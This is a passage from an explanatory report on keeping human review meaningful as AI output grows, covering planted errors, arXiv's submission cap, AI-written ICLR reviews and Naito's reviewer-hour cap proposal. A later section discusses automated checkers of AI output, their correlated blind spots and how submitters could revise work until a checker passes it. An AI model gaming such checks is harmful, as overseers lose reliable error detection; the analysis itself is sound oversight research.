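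Yin and colleagues propose paying the reviewer a bonus for each planted error she corrects. If one item in 20 contains a planted error, a $20 bonus makes a $1 check worthwhile however rare real errors are, at an average cost of $1 per item. The reviewer also has two or three errors to find every day instead of one a month, which should help her stay alert.

The worker must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the AI's output or reusing mistakes that people have already corrected. The employer also needs to remove any planted errors she misses before the work goes out. Planting errors doesn't make real ones more common, so when one item in 1,000 contains a real error, the employer still spends $1,000 on checks for each one caught. If a missed error would cost him $200, he should stop checking every item.

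### Limits on the number of tools

The EU's AI Act lets employers decide how many AI systems one person oversees. A limit on the number of tools is easy to state and enforce, but that number is a poor measure of work. One employee may have five tools that transcribe meetings and book rooms, while her colleague has a single tool that writes 96 drafts a day. A limit of three tools would affect only the first employee, even though her colleague has far more to review. A limit on supervisory load would protect the colleague instead.

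Limiting the number of tools makes more sense if the problem is switching between them. Some workers in BCG's survey described mental clutter from constant switching, and software developers who run several coding agents at once may experience it too. But an employer who set the limit at three because of this survey would be relying on workers' impressions of their own productivity. It would be better to limit some teams to three tools and others to five for a few months, then compare finished work and missed errors.

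A limit will also achieve little where the employer rewards heavy AI use. Help Net Security reports that some organisations judge staff by how much AI they use, for example by counting tokens, the units of text that a model processes. BCG's researchers recommend that companies stop tying productivity measures to how intensively staff use AI. They also found less fatigue where managers took time to answer questions about AI and where teams adopted tools together. The evidence for these changes is no better than the evidence for a limit on tools, but they don't require a company to give up any output.

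### Hours without AI oversight

Rogelberg describes an eight-month study of a 200-person American technology firm by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. AI increased employees' workload and blurred the line between work and free time. The researchers suggest doing AI work in a set block of the day and stepping back before a difficult decision. Like Hallsworth's protected time, these suggestions are not results from a trial.

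Several short blocks of checking seem safer for a reviewer than a single long one. A long block leaves the rest of her day free, but people's vigilance fades when they monitor a system for long periods.

Employers who set protected hours also have to send reviewers fewer items. If a reviewer spends two hours of her 480-minute day away from AI output, she has 360 minutes left, enough for 36 items at ten minutes each. If her employer still sends her 48, she has seven and a half minutes for each, and her checks become weaker.

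Some laws already require chatbots to suggest breaks. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that it is not human. These reminders are meant to protect young people from emotional dependence, and it is unclear how well they work. Success with lonely teenagers would not show that reminders make a tired reviewer more accurate, and reminders do not reduce the amount of work she has to check.

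### Practising the delegated work

Hallsworth would encourage employees to practise some of the tasks that AI has taken over, and Wharton's Prasanna Tambe suggests occasionally removing access to AI. In Black Enterprise's *Those Most Reliant On AI Show Weaker Confidence In Their Own Thinking*, their colleague Ethan Mollick compares this to lifting weights by hand to keep muscle, even though there are easier ways to move a weight.

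The same article reports on a study of 1,923 adults who used AI for simulated office tasks. Those who edited or rejected its suggestions were more confident in their own reasoning than those who accepted them unchanged. But participants chose how to work, so their confidence may have led them to edit or reject suggestions, rather than the reverse.

If the reviewer drafts one item in ten herself for practice, which takes 40 minutes, and reviews the rest in ten minutes each, she averages 13 minutes per item and finishes about 37 a day instead of 48. That may be too large a drop for an experienced reviewer, whose skill may not be in danger, but the case for having trainees draft some items is stronger.

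Practice may also fail to keep people alert. The Polish doctors kept doing many examinations without AI, and if AI caused the drop in their detection rate, that practice was not enough to prevent it.

An employer who plants errors can use them to find out which remedy a reviewer needs. If she misses more of them late in the afternoon or on days with a long queue, she probably has too much to check and should get fewer items. If she misses just as many on quiet mornings, a shorter queue won't help. The employer can then give her a few of the same errors with plenty of time and tell her that something is wrong. If she finds them, she still has the skill but had stopped looking, and more frequent planted errors may be enough. If she still can't find them, she needs practice or training.

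## arXiv's cap on submissions

arXiv is a free website where physicists, mathematicians, computer scientists and others post *preprints*, papers that journals have not yet reviewed. It holds nearly 3 million of them, according to Physics Today. arXiv has less control over its queue than an employer has over the work that reaches her reviewers, because thousands of researchers who don't work for arXiv can send it papers. On 1 October 2026 it limited each person to two new submissions a month, its fourth new restriction in a year.

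### More papers for the same volunteers

A volunteer moderator with an advanced degree in the field looks at each paper before it appears on arXiv. Moderators check whether the paper is in the right subject category, shows scholarly care and contains original research that would interest specialists. They don't check proofs or repeat calculations, though a journal's referees might. They can move the paper to another category, hold it for closer inspection or decline it, and the author can appeal.

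Boboris (2026) announced the cap on arXiv's behalf in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. She explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how many papers one person could write, so moderators only had to restrain the few authors who went well above it. Submissions have grown since, as the table shows.

| September | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
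| 2016 | 9,869 | |
| 2024 | 20,569 | 10% |
| 2025 | 26,646 | 30% |
| 2026 | 40,363 | 51% |

The 2025 figure comes from RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*, a Polish news report, and the others come from Boboris. arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew the most, more than sixfold in two years, according to The Insider (2026).

Other servers are growing too. According to 72news.ru's *Число научных препринтов выросло на четверть за год* (2026), Nature estimates that the most popular servers will receive over 900,000 preprints in 2026, about twice as many as in 2022.

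Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that between 150 and 300 volunteers moderate arXiv. An equal share of September's papers would have been 135 to 269 per volunteer. At a guessed five minutes a paper, that is 11 to 22 hours of work each for the month. The papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, about one for every four or five submissions.

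Moderators can spot some bad papers at a glance. Xataka cites an example from Ralph Wijers, an astronomer who helped to run arXiv, of a four-page paper with fifty subsections, some of them empty. Bad papers take longer to spot when they are well written. In a 2025 study described in Gizmodo's *Despair-Inducing Analysis Shows AI Eroding the Reliability of Science Publishing*, the physicist Paul Ginsparg, arXiv's founder, and others warned that complex language is becoming an unreliable sign of a paper's quality. Moderators therefore have the problem that Maynard described for chatbot users, since good prose no longer shows that the author put in much effort.

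The same study found that authors who apparently used language models posted 33% more papers. The researchers had to infer who used them, and people who take up a new writing tool may have been about to write more anyway. If submissions had kept growing at 10% a year and every author had then produced a third more, the total would have risen by about 61% in two years, well short of the actual 96%. AI tools have improved since the study, which may explain part of the difference, and RMF24 reports that people outside the profession now use AI to produce mathematics papers.

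Rejection rates have also climbed, and the number of papers held for review has climbed faster, according to what Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026). He gave no figures. Moderators spend more time on a held paper than on one they accept or reject immediately, so their workload has probably grown faster than the number of submissions.

### Four restrictions in a year

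arXiv began in October 2025 with two kinds of computer-science paper: surveys, which summarise other people's research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Authors must now show that such a paper has already passed peer review elsewhere. arXiv was receiving "hundreds of review articles every month", as 404 Media quotes it, and many were little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder. The following month SocArXiv, a similar server for the social sciences, temporarily stopped accepting papers about AI altogether.

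Gault (2026) reports that in January 2026 arXiv began requiring newcomers to have an endorsement from an established arXiv author. Previously, they needed only an academic email address.

In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output without checking it. Moderators need "incontrovertible evidence", such as references to papers that don't exist or a chatbot's offer to revise its summary, left in the text. A moderator flags the paper, the head of the subject section confirms the evidence, and the author may appeal, according to ETV Bharat (2026). Thomas Dietterich, who announced the ban, said offenders would have to get their papers through peer review before posting them on arXiv once the ban ended. Sigurðsson describes a milder practice, in which arXiv requires peer review only in some cases and typically drops the requirement after three peer-reviewed papers.

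The limit on quantity followed on 1 October 2026. Each person may submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three under consideration at once. The Insider reports that the limit of three dates from 2024. arXiv had also long let moderators limit individual authors at their discretion.

A paper with several authors counts only toward the submitter's cap. Rejected papers count, because moderators have spent time on them, but papers that the author withdraws before publication don't. Revisions don't count either, though after the fifth version they are limited to one a week.

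When moderation is slow, the limit of three can be the stricter one. If an author submits two papers in October and moderators are still holding both in November, she can submit only one more.

### What moderators have to do under each rule

Someone has to find bad content before arXiv can ban its authors. arXiv uses a detection program and accepts complaints from readers, but people still have to examine the evidence and hear appeals. Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubted that this could work at scale. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), he cites an estimate by Zhao and colleagues that authors will post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year. He argues that pursuing them all would create a great deal of work, while pursuing only a few would give authors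 little reason to fear a ban.

The workload may be less of a problem than he suggests. Screening 40,000 submissions a month at five minutes each takes about 40,000 hours a year. If there were 3,000 ban cases a year and each took an hour, they would add 7 or 8%. The extra work would fall mostly on a few section heads, though, and a case could easily take more than an hour if the author fought the ban.

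The ban also catches only careless authors. Someone who generates ten worthless papers and has a program check that the references exist will leave no incontrovertible evidence. Readers are still slightly better off, because the references at least exist.

Software can apply the two-paper limit without judging the papers, which makes the limit easy to enforce and hard to dispute. However, a major discovery counts toward the limit just as a worthless paper does. If an author submits two worthless papers, moderators still have to read and reject both.

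The other two rules shift work to people outside arXiv. Journals and conferences judge the surveys, and established authors decide which newcomers to endorse. The endorsement rule also makes the limit harder to evade. Without it, someone with ten papers could spread them across five accounts, but now each new account needs an established author to vouch for it.

### Who bears the cost of the limit

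The day after the limit began, the biologist Prachee Avasthi published one of the fullest cases against it. Avasthi (2026), who drafted her post with the help of the chatbot Claude, argues that arXiv is tying the pace of science to the number of hours volunteers have. She writes that people who use AI well can get from a question to a result in days and will reach the limit first. She also gives examples of people who could reach it without doing anything wrong, including a laboratory with three papers to post after two years' work, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline.

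The laboratory can easily avoid the limit. arXiv advises co-authors to coordinate who submits, so five colleagues can post ten papers a month between them. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round the limit by taking turns. The student is worse off, because nobody else can reasonably submit her thesis. The limit therefore restricts people who work alone more than it restricts productive groups, and someone new to research may also have to find an endorser first.

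Avasthi points out that a *paper mill*, a business that produces papers for sale, can rotate submitters too. It would need many endorsed accounts, which are harder to get than email addresses, but a mill whose customers are established researchers may already have them.

arXiv's main defence is fairness to other authors. Dietterich says that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Avasthi replies that arXiv should then restrict those authors and leave everyone else alone. This is her best argument, since moderators already had the power to do so. But using it takes time as well, because a moderator has to identify each author, set a limit and answer the complaints. A limit that applies to everyone avoids these disputes by inconveniencing some people who did nothing to deserve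 it.

She also objects that authors will censor themselves, because a rejection uses up half the month's allowance. arXiv wants this to some extent. Authors used to risk almost nothing by submitting a doubtful paper, while a moderator spent several minutes on it. Now they risk part of their allowance. But the cap will also deter authors with unusual ideas or negative results, which journals tend to refuse too and which have few other outlets.

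Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and decides what to expect of authors who use AI. Avasthi notes that arXiv has promised to monitor and adjust the limit but hasn't given conditions for lifting it.

Some papers may move to other servers. RMF24 mentions Hexagon, a new site for AI-generated papers that people have yet to verify or fully understand. This could help readers, who would know what kind of paper they were reading. But many authors will prefer arXiv for the status. Richardson observes that in computer science, simply having a paper on arXiv can confer status, and this is also why its moderators are overworked.

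### Checking less, or checking with machines

arXiv could instead have let moderators check less, or posted everything. One bad preprint does little harm in most of its subjects. Ginsparg has said that a crazy theory of cosmology would do no lasting damage if it slipped through, 72news.ru reports. He was explaining why physicists post preprints more readily than medical researchers, whose errors could reach patients.

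The same article describes a comparison of about 73,000 biomedical preprints with their published versions. Journals had substantially revised the main conclusions of only 10%. This is limited support for checking less, because the comparison used only summaries, and only of preprints that journals had accepted. It can't show what would happen to the papers that moderators now reject.

The larger problem with posting everything is that it would waste readers' time. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told RMF24 that he can no longer look through each day's new papers without AI tools. Suppose 200 people each spend a minute on a worthless paper before giving up. A five-minute check that stops the paper saves them 200 minutes in total. Checking then saves more time than it takes if it stops more than one such paper in every 40 checked, even though no single paper would have done much harm.

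Machines could also take over some of the checking, and ScienceAlert suggests that the answer to the flood of submissions may involve more AI. Avasthi proposes that authors attach their data, code and a record of how they used AI, so that software can test whether the statistics and figures follow from the data. Papers that included these materials would go through quickly, and the others would wait for closer scrutiny. This would suit a data analysis better than a philosophical argument about quantum mechanics, and it would not show whether a paper was needed.

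Sigurðsson says that many tools are possible, but that testing and deploying them takes a lot of work. They also become outdated quickly because AI improves and authors adapt, whereas a limit of two papers will still work when the next model comes out.

### The first month

In October, the limit's first month, arXiv received 42,000 new papers, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer, and the daily average rose by less than 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,355. If growth had continued at the previous year's average rate, the daily average would have risen by about 3.5%. The limit may have slowed growth slightly, but one month is too little to judge by, because monthly figures also vary with conference deadlines.

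A limit per person doesn't limit the total. If 21,000 people submit two papers each, arXiv receives 42,000. In the example of the reviewer with 96 items, a cap of 48 guaranteed her ten minutes for each item. arXiv's moderators have no such guarantee, because more people can always submit.

The total also isn't the best measure of whether the limit works. If a few prolific authors were sending the papers that took longest to judge, the limit could ease moderators' work even with 42,000 submissions. Checking this would require arXiv to publish how long papers wait, how many papers moderators reject, and how many come from people who used to submit more than two a month.

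### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

arXiv's rules for computer-science surveys and position papers, and for authors returning from a ban, rely on peer review elsewhere. These rules help only if the reviewers read the papers. Some reviewers may not have read them for ICLR 2026, the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

The evidence comes from Pangram Labs, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a chatbot had written reviews he received, and he publicly asked for someone to investigate. Pangram ran its detector on all of the conference's roughly 75,800 reviews. Nature reported in November 2025 that the detector classified 21% of them, about 15,900, as fully AI-written and found signs of AI use in more than half.

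The estimate depends on how often the detector is wrong. Assuming it catches every AI-written review, the true share is about 20% if it wrongly flags 1% of human reviews, and about 17% if it wrongly flags 5%. Pangram says its false alarms are much rarer than that, but it sells the detector. The detector may also miss some AI-written reviews, which would make the true share higher. The rough size of the estimate is therefore believable if the detector works about as well on these reviews as Pangram says.

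It is harder to tell how many reviewers had left the judging to a chatbot. A reviewer may read a paper carefully, make notes and ask a chatbot to turn them into prose, perhaps because English is not her first language. The detector could count her review as fully AI-written even though the judgement was hers. Another reviewer may ask a chatbot what is wrong with a paper and reword the answer, and the detector may then count his review as human-written.

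arXiv announced its limit, and authors could complain about it the next day. At ICLR, thousands of reviewers privately decided to save time. If even half of the flagged reviews involved no real reading, the conference lost about a tenth of its human checks without anyone having decided that it should. The organisers' records would still have looked normal, because each paper received about four reviews.

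Most papers probably still had some human readers. If AI-written reviews were spread at random, about 61% of papers with four reviews would have received at least one, but only about one in 500 would have had all four written by AI. Proof of acceptance is therefore still somewhat useful to an arXiv moderator, but it doesn't show how many people read the paper.

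## A proposal to cap what reaches human reviewers

A limit on each person's submissions, like arXiv's, protects reviewers only if the number of people submitting doesn't rise much. *Flow-by-Flow*, an August 2026 preprint by Naito, proposes also capping the hours reviewers spend on review, so that excess submissions have to wait. Naito, its only author, works at the research institute of UTIE Instruments, a Japanese company. No institution has tried the whole design.

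Naito's proposal is meant for institutions where mistakes are costly and anyone may submit, such as patent offices, courts and journals. A hospital, by contrast, has a limited number of doctors, so their output should level off once they have all adopted AI. In the first version of the paper, Naito accepts that better supervision may be enough there.

### Why hiring doesn't keep up

The argument starts from an inequality. Review is real only if

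V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. The reviewer with 96 items at ten minutes each has 960 minutes of work and 480 minutes to do it in. Above the limit, reviewers keep approving and rejecting as before, but some of their decisions become a formality.

Naito divides L into three tasks. First, the reviewer works out what kind of statement she is reading, since a fact and an opinion need different checks. She then judges it, and finally acts on her judgement, for example by writing a notice explaining why the office is rejecting an application. Better AI may shorten the judging, but someone still has to act on each result.

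The load is V times L, so modest growth in both makes it grow quickly. If submissions rise by 15% a year and the time to review each one rises by 13% a year, the load grows by 30% a year. The table shows the effect on a hypothetical office that is using half its capacity today and hires the same number of reviewers every year.

| Year | Load | Capacity, adding 20 a year | Capacity, adding 40 a year |
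|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 110 | 160 | 220 |
| 6 | 241 | 220 | 340 |
| 9 | 530 | 280 | 460 |

The load exceeds capacity in year 6, or in year 9 if the office hires twice as many people each year. The load grows by 15 in the first year and by 122 in the ninth, so hiring a fixed number of people each year cannot keep up for long.

Naito calculates how much time a single large improvement would add if load grew by 30% a year and capacity then stayed constant. Doubling capacity adds 2.6 years, the time the load takes to double. Cutting the load by 95% adds 11.4 years, the time it takes to grow twentyfold. Slowing the growth works much better. An office whose load is half its capacity would reach its limit in 2.6 years at 30% growth, but in 5 years at 15% and 14 at 5%.

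The mathematics is sound, but load may not keep growing at a compound rate. American patent applications fell by 9% in 2025, as Davis reported in *US Patent Applications Plunge After Years Of Growth* (2026). In South Korea, the average wait for a patent examination dropped from 16.1 months in 2024 to 14.7 in 2025, according to 박 (2026), in *[기고] 소프트뱅크의 특허 폭탄, AI 시대 새로운 전쟁이 시작됐다*, though 박 warns of mass filing with AI. Naito also admits that he has better evidence for growth in the number of submissions than for growth in the time each one takes.

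### Japan's December surge

The most dramatic patent figures come from Japan, where the Japan Patent Office (JPO) received 82,188 applications in December 2025, 169% more than a year earlier (JPO, *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests*, 2026). Without that increase of about 51,600, filings in 2025 would have been flat. Naito cites a Japanese press report that links the surge to companies' growing use of AI to cut costs.

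Japanese examiners, however, take up an application only after someone has requested and paid for an examination. The Japan Patent Office at first counted 19,914 such requests in December, 6% more than a year earlier, but later revised the number to 18,481, 1.4% fewer than a year earlier. Mondaq's *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* likewise found no major change in how long applicants waited for a first response.

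Examiners may still have to do this work later, since applicants have three years from filing to request an examination. But some of these applications may never need one. 박 describes how SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, became the largest holder of generative-AI patent filings almost entirely through documents published in 2025. He suspects that many of these filings are defensive. Once a company has published an idea, its rivals can no longer patent it, even if the company never gets a patent itself.

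Examiners don't have to judge a defensive application unless someone requests its examination, but they do have to search it when checking whether other applicants' inventions are new. Many such filings could therefore make each examination take longer, even if the number of examinations stays the same. L could plausibly grow this way, but nobody has measured the effect.

Japan's arrangement already resembles part of Naito's proposal. Filing secures the legal date that decides who was first, and the office can do the expensive work of examination later. The examination fee is 138,000 yen plus 4,000 yen per claim (a numbered statement of what the patent would protect). That fee may be one reason the surge in applications has not led to a surge in examination requests.

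### Scoring an application by counting

Naito would estimate each submission's demand on reviewers without reading it. Software would count a few features, such as the claims, pages and cited references in a patent application, and divide each count by the median for past applications in the same field. It would then multiply the results:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × max(1, x₃)^w₃

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three ratios, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ reflect how strongly each feature affects review time. The "max" means a ratio below 1 counts as 1, so an application at or below the median on all three features scores 1.

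The table scores an invented application with all the weights set to 1.

| Feature | This application | Median | Ratio | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 45 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Pages | 60 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| References | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 1 |

Its score is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. If the short list of references had counted as 0.5, the score would have been 3, and applicants could have offset dozens of extra claims by citing fewer references.

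Naito multiplies the features because an examiner may have to compare every claim with every reference, so tripling the claims and doubling the references could mean six times as many comparisons. He would take the medians from a period before generative AI was common, because if everyone began filing longer applications, current medians would rise too and the scores would stay the same.

Patent offices already treat such counts as a sign of extra work. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. In a study of more than 200,000 applications there, those with more claims took longer to examine. But examination also took longer when the office was busier, so some of that time must have been waiting rather than work. Nobody has compared Naito's combined score with the hours reviewers spend. He says each institution would have to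 make this comparison with its own records before using the score, and should add the features instead of multiplying them if that predicts review time better.

Applicants would also adapt. After the European office introduced higher fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims without giving up any breadth of protection. Patent descriptions have been growing for two decades in a system that charges for claims but effectively not for length. The combined score is supposed to prevent such adaptation, because an applicant who reduces one feature in the score will often have to increase another.

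The proposal would not always work. Suppose the applicant in the example merges the 45 claims into 15 and expands the description to 90 pages. The score falls from 6 to 3, although the examiner still has the same invention to assess. A language model can do this rewriting in minutes, and Naito expects the score to become less useful as models improve.

### The cap and the waiting room

The cap is simpler. An office might decide that its examiners will spend a total of 100 hours a week on review. They take applications in order, examine each one to the required depth, and leave whatever remains for the following week. If an application takes three times as long as predicted from its score, they finish fewer applications that week rather than hurry.

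To set the cap, the office would compare its reviewers' past workloads with their errors and choose a number below the point where errors begin to rise. Naito, too, would plant errors from time to time.

The cap protects reviewers but doesn't shorten the queue. If submissions equal capacity today and grow by 30% a year under a fixed cap, the office can review only 27% of new submissions after five years and 7% after ten. It has to turn the rest away or let the backlog grow, so Naito wants to control how much enters the queue.

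Submissions would join the queue directly if they scored below a set threshold and came from people who had not used up their allowance. The rest would take a slower route, which he calls the *exceedance pathway*. He sets four requirements for it.

| Requirement | Reason |
|---|---|
| Nobody judges the content | An AI judge makes mistakes and people learn to fool it, while a human judge uses up review time |
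| The route takes no reviewer time for each submission | Otherwise reviewers would be as overloaded as before |
| A verified person pays with their own time | Fake accounts could multiply a person's allowance, and a fee high enough to stop a rich company would exclude many others |
| Every submission carries its own cost | If one payment or certificate covered a whole batch, extra AI-written copies would again cost almost nothing |

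To show that one mechanism can meet all four, Naito describes a waiting room. The submitter shows an identity document on arrival and again on leaving, then receives a passcode that admits one submission to the queue. The wait is

waiting time = T × S ÷ S₀

where T is a base time, such as two hours, and S₀ is the threshold score. If the threshold is 3, the application that scored 6 requires four hours. Someone with 100,000 AI drafts of that size would have to sit through 100,000 such waits or hire people to do it.

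This would stop only submissions of little value. If an hour of waiting costs $30, the four-hour wait costs $120, which would deter someone who files thousands of weak applications in the hope that a few are worth something. An application with an expected value of $10,000 would still be worth submitting unless the base time rose above 166 hours.

Naito offers the waiting room as proof that the four requirements are compatible. He does not recommend it as it stands, and he would welcome a less burdensome mechanism that meets the requirements.

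### A simulation with assumed numbers

Naito then simulated how long an institution could avoid overload. He compared hiring and improving supervision alone with two alternatives: a limit on each person's submissions, and the same limit combined with the score. He ran the simulation 100,000 times, each time drawing the growth rates and other unknowns at random from ranges he had chosen.

| Strategy | Typical first year of overload | Demand beyond capacity in year 10 |
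|---|---|---|
| More supervision only | Year 5 | 82% |
| Limit on submissions | Year 5 | 63% |
| Limit and score | Year 8 | 50% |

The limit and score together produced a median gain of three years and outlasted supervision alone in 91% of draws. Naito cited a similar figure, 90.8%, in the abstract of the paper's first version as a sign that the design performs better. In the current version, Naito explains that the percentage summarises the assumed ranges and is not evidence that the design works.

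The most important assumption is that the score cuts the load by 50 to 95% at first and that this effect takes between 5 and 50 years to wear off. Naito has no data for either range. If the effect wears off within about six years, the design loses its advantage in most draws, however strong the effect was at the start. He thinks applicants might learn to get round the score within one or two years. In a field with moderate growth where applicants learned to do this in two years, the full design outlasted supervision alone in 25% of draws, while supervision alone did better in 43%.

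The growth rates assumed in the simulation made an overload almost certain. Submissions grow by 10 to 27% a year and the time each one needs grows by 10 to 40%, so the total load grows by 21 to 78% every year for 30 years. The simulation also starts with reviewers using at most half their capacity, which is hard to reconcile with a patent office where people wait more than a year.

When Naito assumed that review time per submission doesn't grow, a limit on submissions prevented overload for all 30 years. This follows from the set-up, because the load begins at half of capacity or less and the limit lets submissions no more than double. So a limit is enough if submissions become more numerous but not harder to review. The score is worth considering only if people respond to the limit by packing more into each submission.

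He therefore recommends starting with the limit and the cap, adding the score if submissions become denser, and dropping the score once people have learned to evade it.

### Can AI check AI?

A machine that reviewed submissions reliably would make much of this proposal unnecessary. Naito objects that every machine checker needs checking in turn, because the law holds a person responsible for the decision. This objection goes back to an earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026).

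The third corollary of Naito's growth result is that load never overtakes capacity if capacity grows at the same compound rate. He considers this unrealistic for trained human reviewers, since their number would have to grow as fast as AI-assisted output. But an organisation can double its machine reviewers by paying for more computing, so capacity could keep pace if their work counts towards it.

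People who are responsible for others' work don't usually redo all of it. The head of a patent office doesn't read most of her examiners' decisions. She relies on knowing roughly how often they are wrong, and she could learn roughly how often a machine is wrong by checking a sample of its decisions.

Suppose a machine approves 10,000 applications a year and a reviewer thoroughly examines a random sample of 300. If she finds no errors that are serious, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approvals contain a serious error. She could be about as confident with the same size sample if the machine approved a million. So if the employer cares about the error rate, checking the machine takes no longer when it produces more, and Naito's chain of checkers ends with the reviewer.

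But if the employer cares about the number of errors, the work does grow. An error rate of one per cent means 100 errors in 10,000 approvals and 10,000 in a million. To be equally confident that a million approvals contain fewer than 100 errors, she would have to examine 30,000 of them, the same 3% share as before, and find nothing wrong.

Naito is thinking of the total number of harmful products approved. In his example, an agency receives three times as many applications while better screening halves its error rate, so it approves 50% more harmful products than before. This total is the right thing for a drug regulator to count.

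Even so, examining only 3% of the approvals cuts the load by 97%. By Naito's formula, with load growing at 30% a year, that would gain more than 13 years, compared with the three years his own design gains in the simulation. The comparison optimistically assumes that the machine becomes a hundred times more accurate as approvals rise from 10,000 to a million, and that the reviewer notices every serious error in her sample. But it shows that people can check the machine's reviews with much less work than it would take to review everything themselves.

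*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (Hill, 2026) considers what organisations might do if machine evaluation became very cheap. Its example is Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, which returns a decision and a probability instead of prose. The company named it after William Stanley Jevons, the economist who noticed that using coal more efficiently can increase the total amount people burn. Hill suggests that cheaper evaluation might likewise lead organisations to evaluate far more. The paper reports no experiment, and the figures for Jev's speed and cost come from the company.

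Machine checking could offer greater coverage. A firm that now checks one transaction in ten by hand could have a machine check them all, which would address the main weakness of sampling.

Adding more AI checkers may improve safety less than expected, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hill cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading language models judged whether one statement follows from another, and together provided about as much information as two independent judges. If independent checkers each missed one error in ten, nine would all miss the same error once in a billion cases, while two would both miss it once in a hundred. The analogy is rough, and patent work is a different task, but an organisation that treats nine approvals as nine independent opinions will be overconfident.

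A checker also can't notice what it never receives. If a summary of a drug trial omits that the benefit appeared only in younger patients, a machine can assess the summary perfectly and still approve the drug for everyone. Checking the same summary again won't reveal the omission, so somebody has to compare it with the original.

Automated evaluation could even give people more to do. Suppose a firm has 10,000 transactions and its staff check 1,000 by hand. If a machine checks all 10,000 and refers 5% of them to the staff, they have 500 cases to check. If it refers 15%, they have 1,500. Hill leaves open which outcome is more likely. In Naito's terms, the referred cases are a new V, and their number will grow as fast as the total number of transactions unless the machine refers a smaller and smaller share.

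When anyone can submit applications to an institution, an applicant can first run a similar checker and revise the application until it passes. The errors that reach the office will then tend to be those the checker misses. A reviewer who checks a sample should eventually discover this, but perhaps only after the office has granted many bad patents. This is the best reason to doubt machine review in patent offices, although applicants could game Naito's score in the same way.

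Naito accepts that his argument would lose its force if programs could mechanically verify a growing share of what people submit. That is realistic for formal proofs and partly realistic for software, where a program can at least run the tests. It is much less realistic for judging whether an invention would have been obvious to an expert. A patent office could use machines for the parts of an examination they can do, such as finding earlier inventions, and keep a cap for the parts that need an examiner.

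### Who would do the waiting

The waiting room would be hardest on people with disabilities, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries. Naito suggests regional offices, waiting online, and waivers for hardship. He prefers making people wait to charging them a fee because everyone has the same number of hours in a day. But some people have less free time than others, and a company can pay someone to wait.

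Judging by Japanese fees, a company might hardly notice the cost of a four-hour wait. Examining the application with 45 claims costs 318,000 yen, and paying someone an assumed 2,000 yen an hour to wait would add 8,000 yen, or 2.5%. Even 50,000 such applications would need only about a hundred people waiting full time for a year. Naito replies that a company is still limited by the number of people it can mobilise. That is true, but needing a hundred people would not limit a large corporation much. An inventor who looks after small children might find it harder to spare the four hours.

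His better defence is that an overloaded institution rations review even without a cap. Hurried reviewers may judge a submission by the author's university or reputation, which hurts unknown authors, and the errors they miss hurt patients or litigants who never dealt with the institution. A published limit at least lets people see and contest the rule.

Naito also argues that a right to submit is not a right to immediate processing, and compares his design to hospitals, which treat everyone but not all at once. The comparison partly undermines his case, because a hospital nurse examines each patient to decide who is most urgent, whereas Naito forbids anyone to look at the content. His design therefore protects reviewers' time but doesn't improve what they spend it on. A long application for an important vaccine would wait, while a short one for a useless gadget would go straight into the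 queue.

Delay can harm applicants too. If examiners finish ten applications a week and 520 are waiting, a new one will wait about a year. Naito would protect the applicant's legal date from the moment of filing, so a rival could not get ahead of her in the meantime. But a small company that needs a patent to attract investors would still have to wait for the decision. Naito would exempt urgent types of proceeding, such as requests for emergency court orders.

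### Legal obstacles

In 2007 the United States Patent and Trademark Office adopted a much milder limit. The rule allowed applicants 25 claims as of right, including at most five independent claims, which do not refer to another claim. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office rescinded it in 2009.

American applicants defeated a limit on complexity, but they still pay the office extra for more than 20 claims, more than three independent claims or more than 100 sheets of paper. That is awkward for Naito, whose third requirement rules out fees as the way to exceed the limit. He would accept them only as one part of a larger design.

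A mandatory wait would face other obstacles. TRIPS, an international agreement on intellectual property, requires countries to grant patents within a reasonable period and without unwarranted delays. An office with a growing backlog might break this rule even without a cap, but a cap would make the delay official policy. Many countries also guarantee that offices will accept applications promptly, so they would need new legislation to impose a wait. If only one country did so, applicants could file elsewhere first.

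Courts would have even less freedom to cap filings, because access to courts is a right. They already limit the length of some documents, and California can require people who repeatedly bring baseless lawsuits to get a judge's permission to file another. But reviewing these requests takes a judge's time and requires her to assess the merits of the case, both of which Naito wants to avoid.

He therefore expects journals and private platforms to try the proposal first, since they can limit submissions and cap reviewers' hours without a change in the law. He would leave the waiting room out of these first trials. If the journals also recorded how long each review took, they could check whether long manuscripts with many references need as much extra time as the score predicts.

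## Code review when AI writes most of the code

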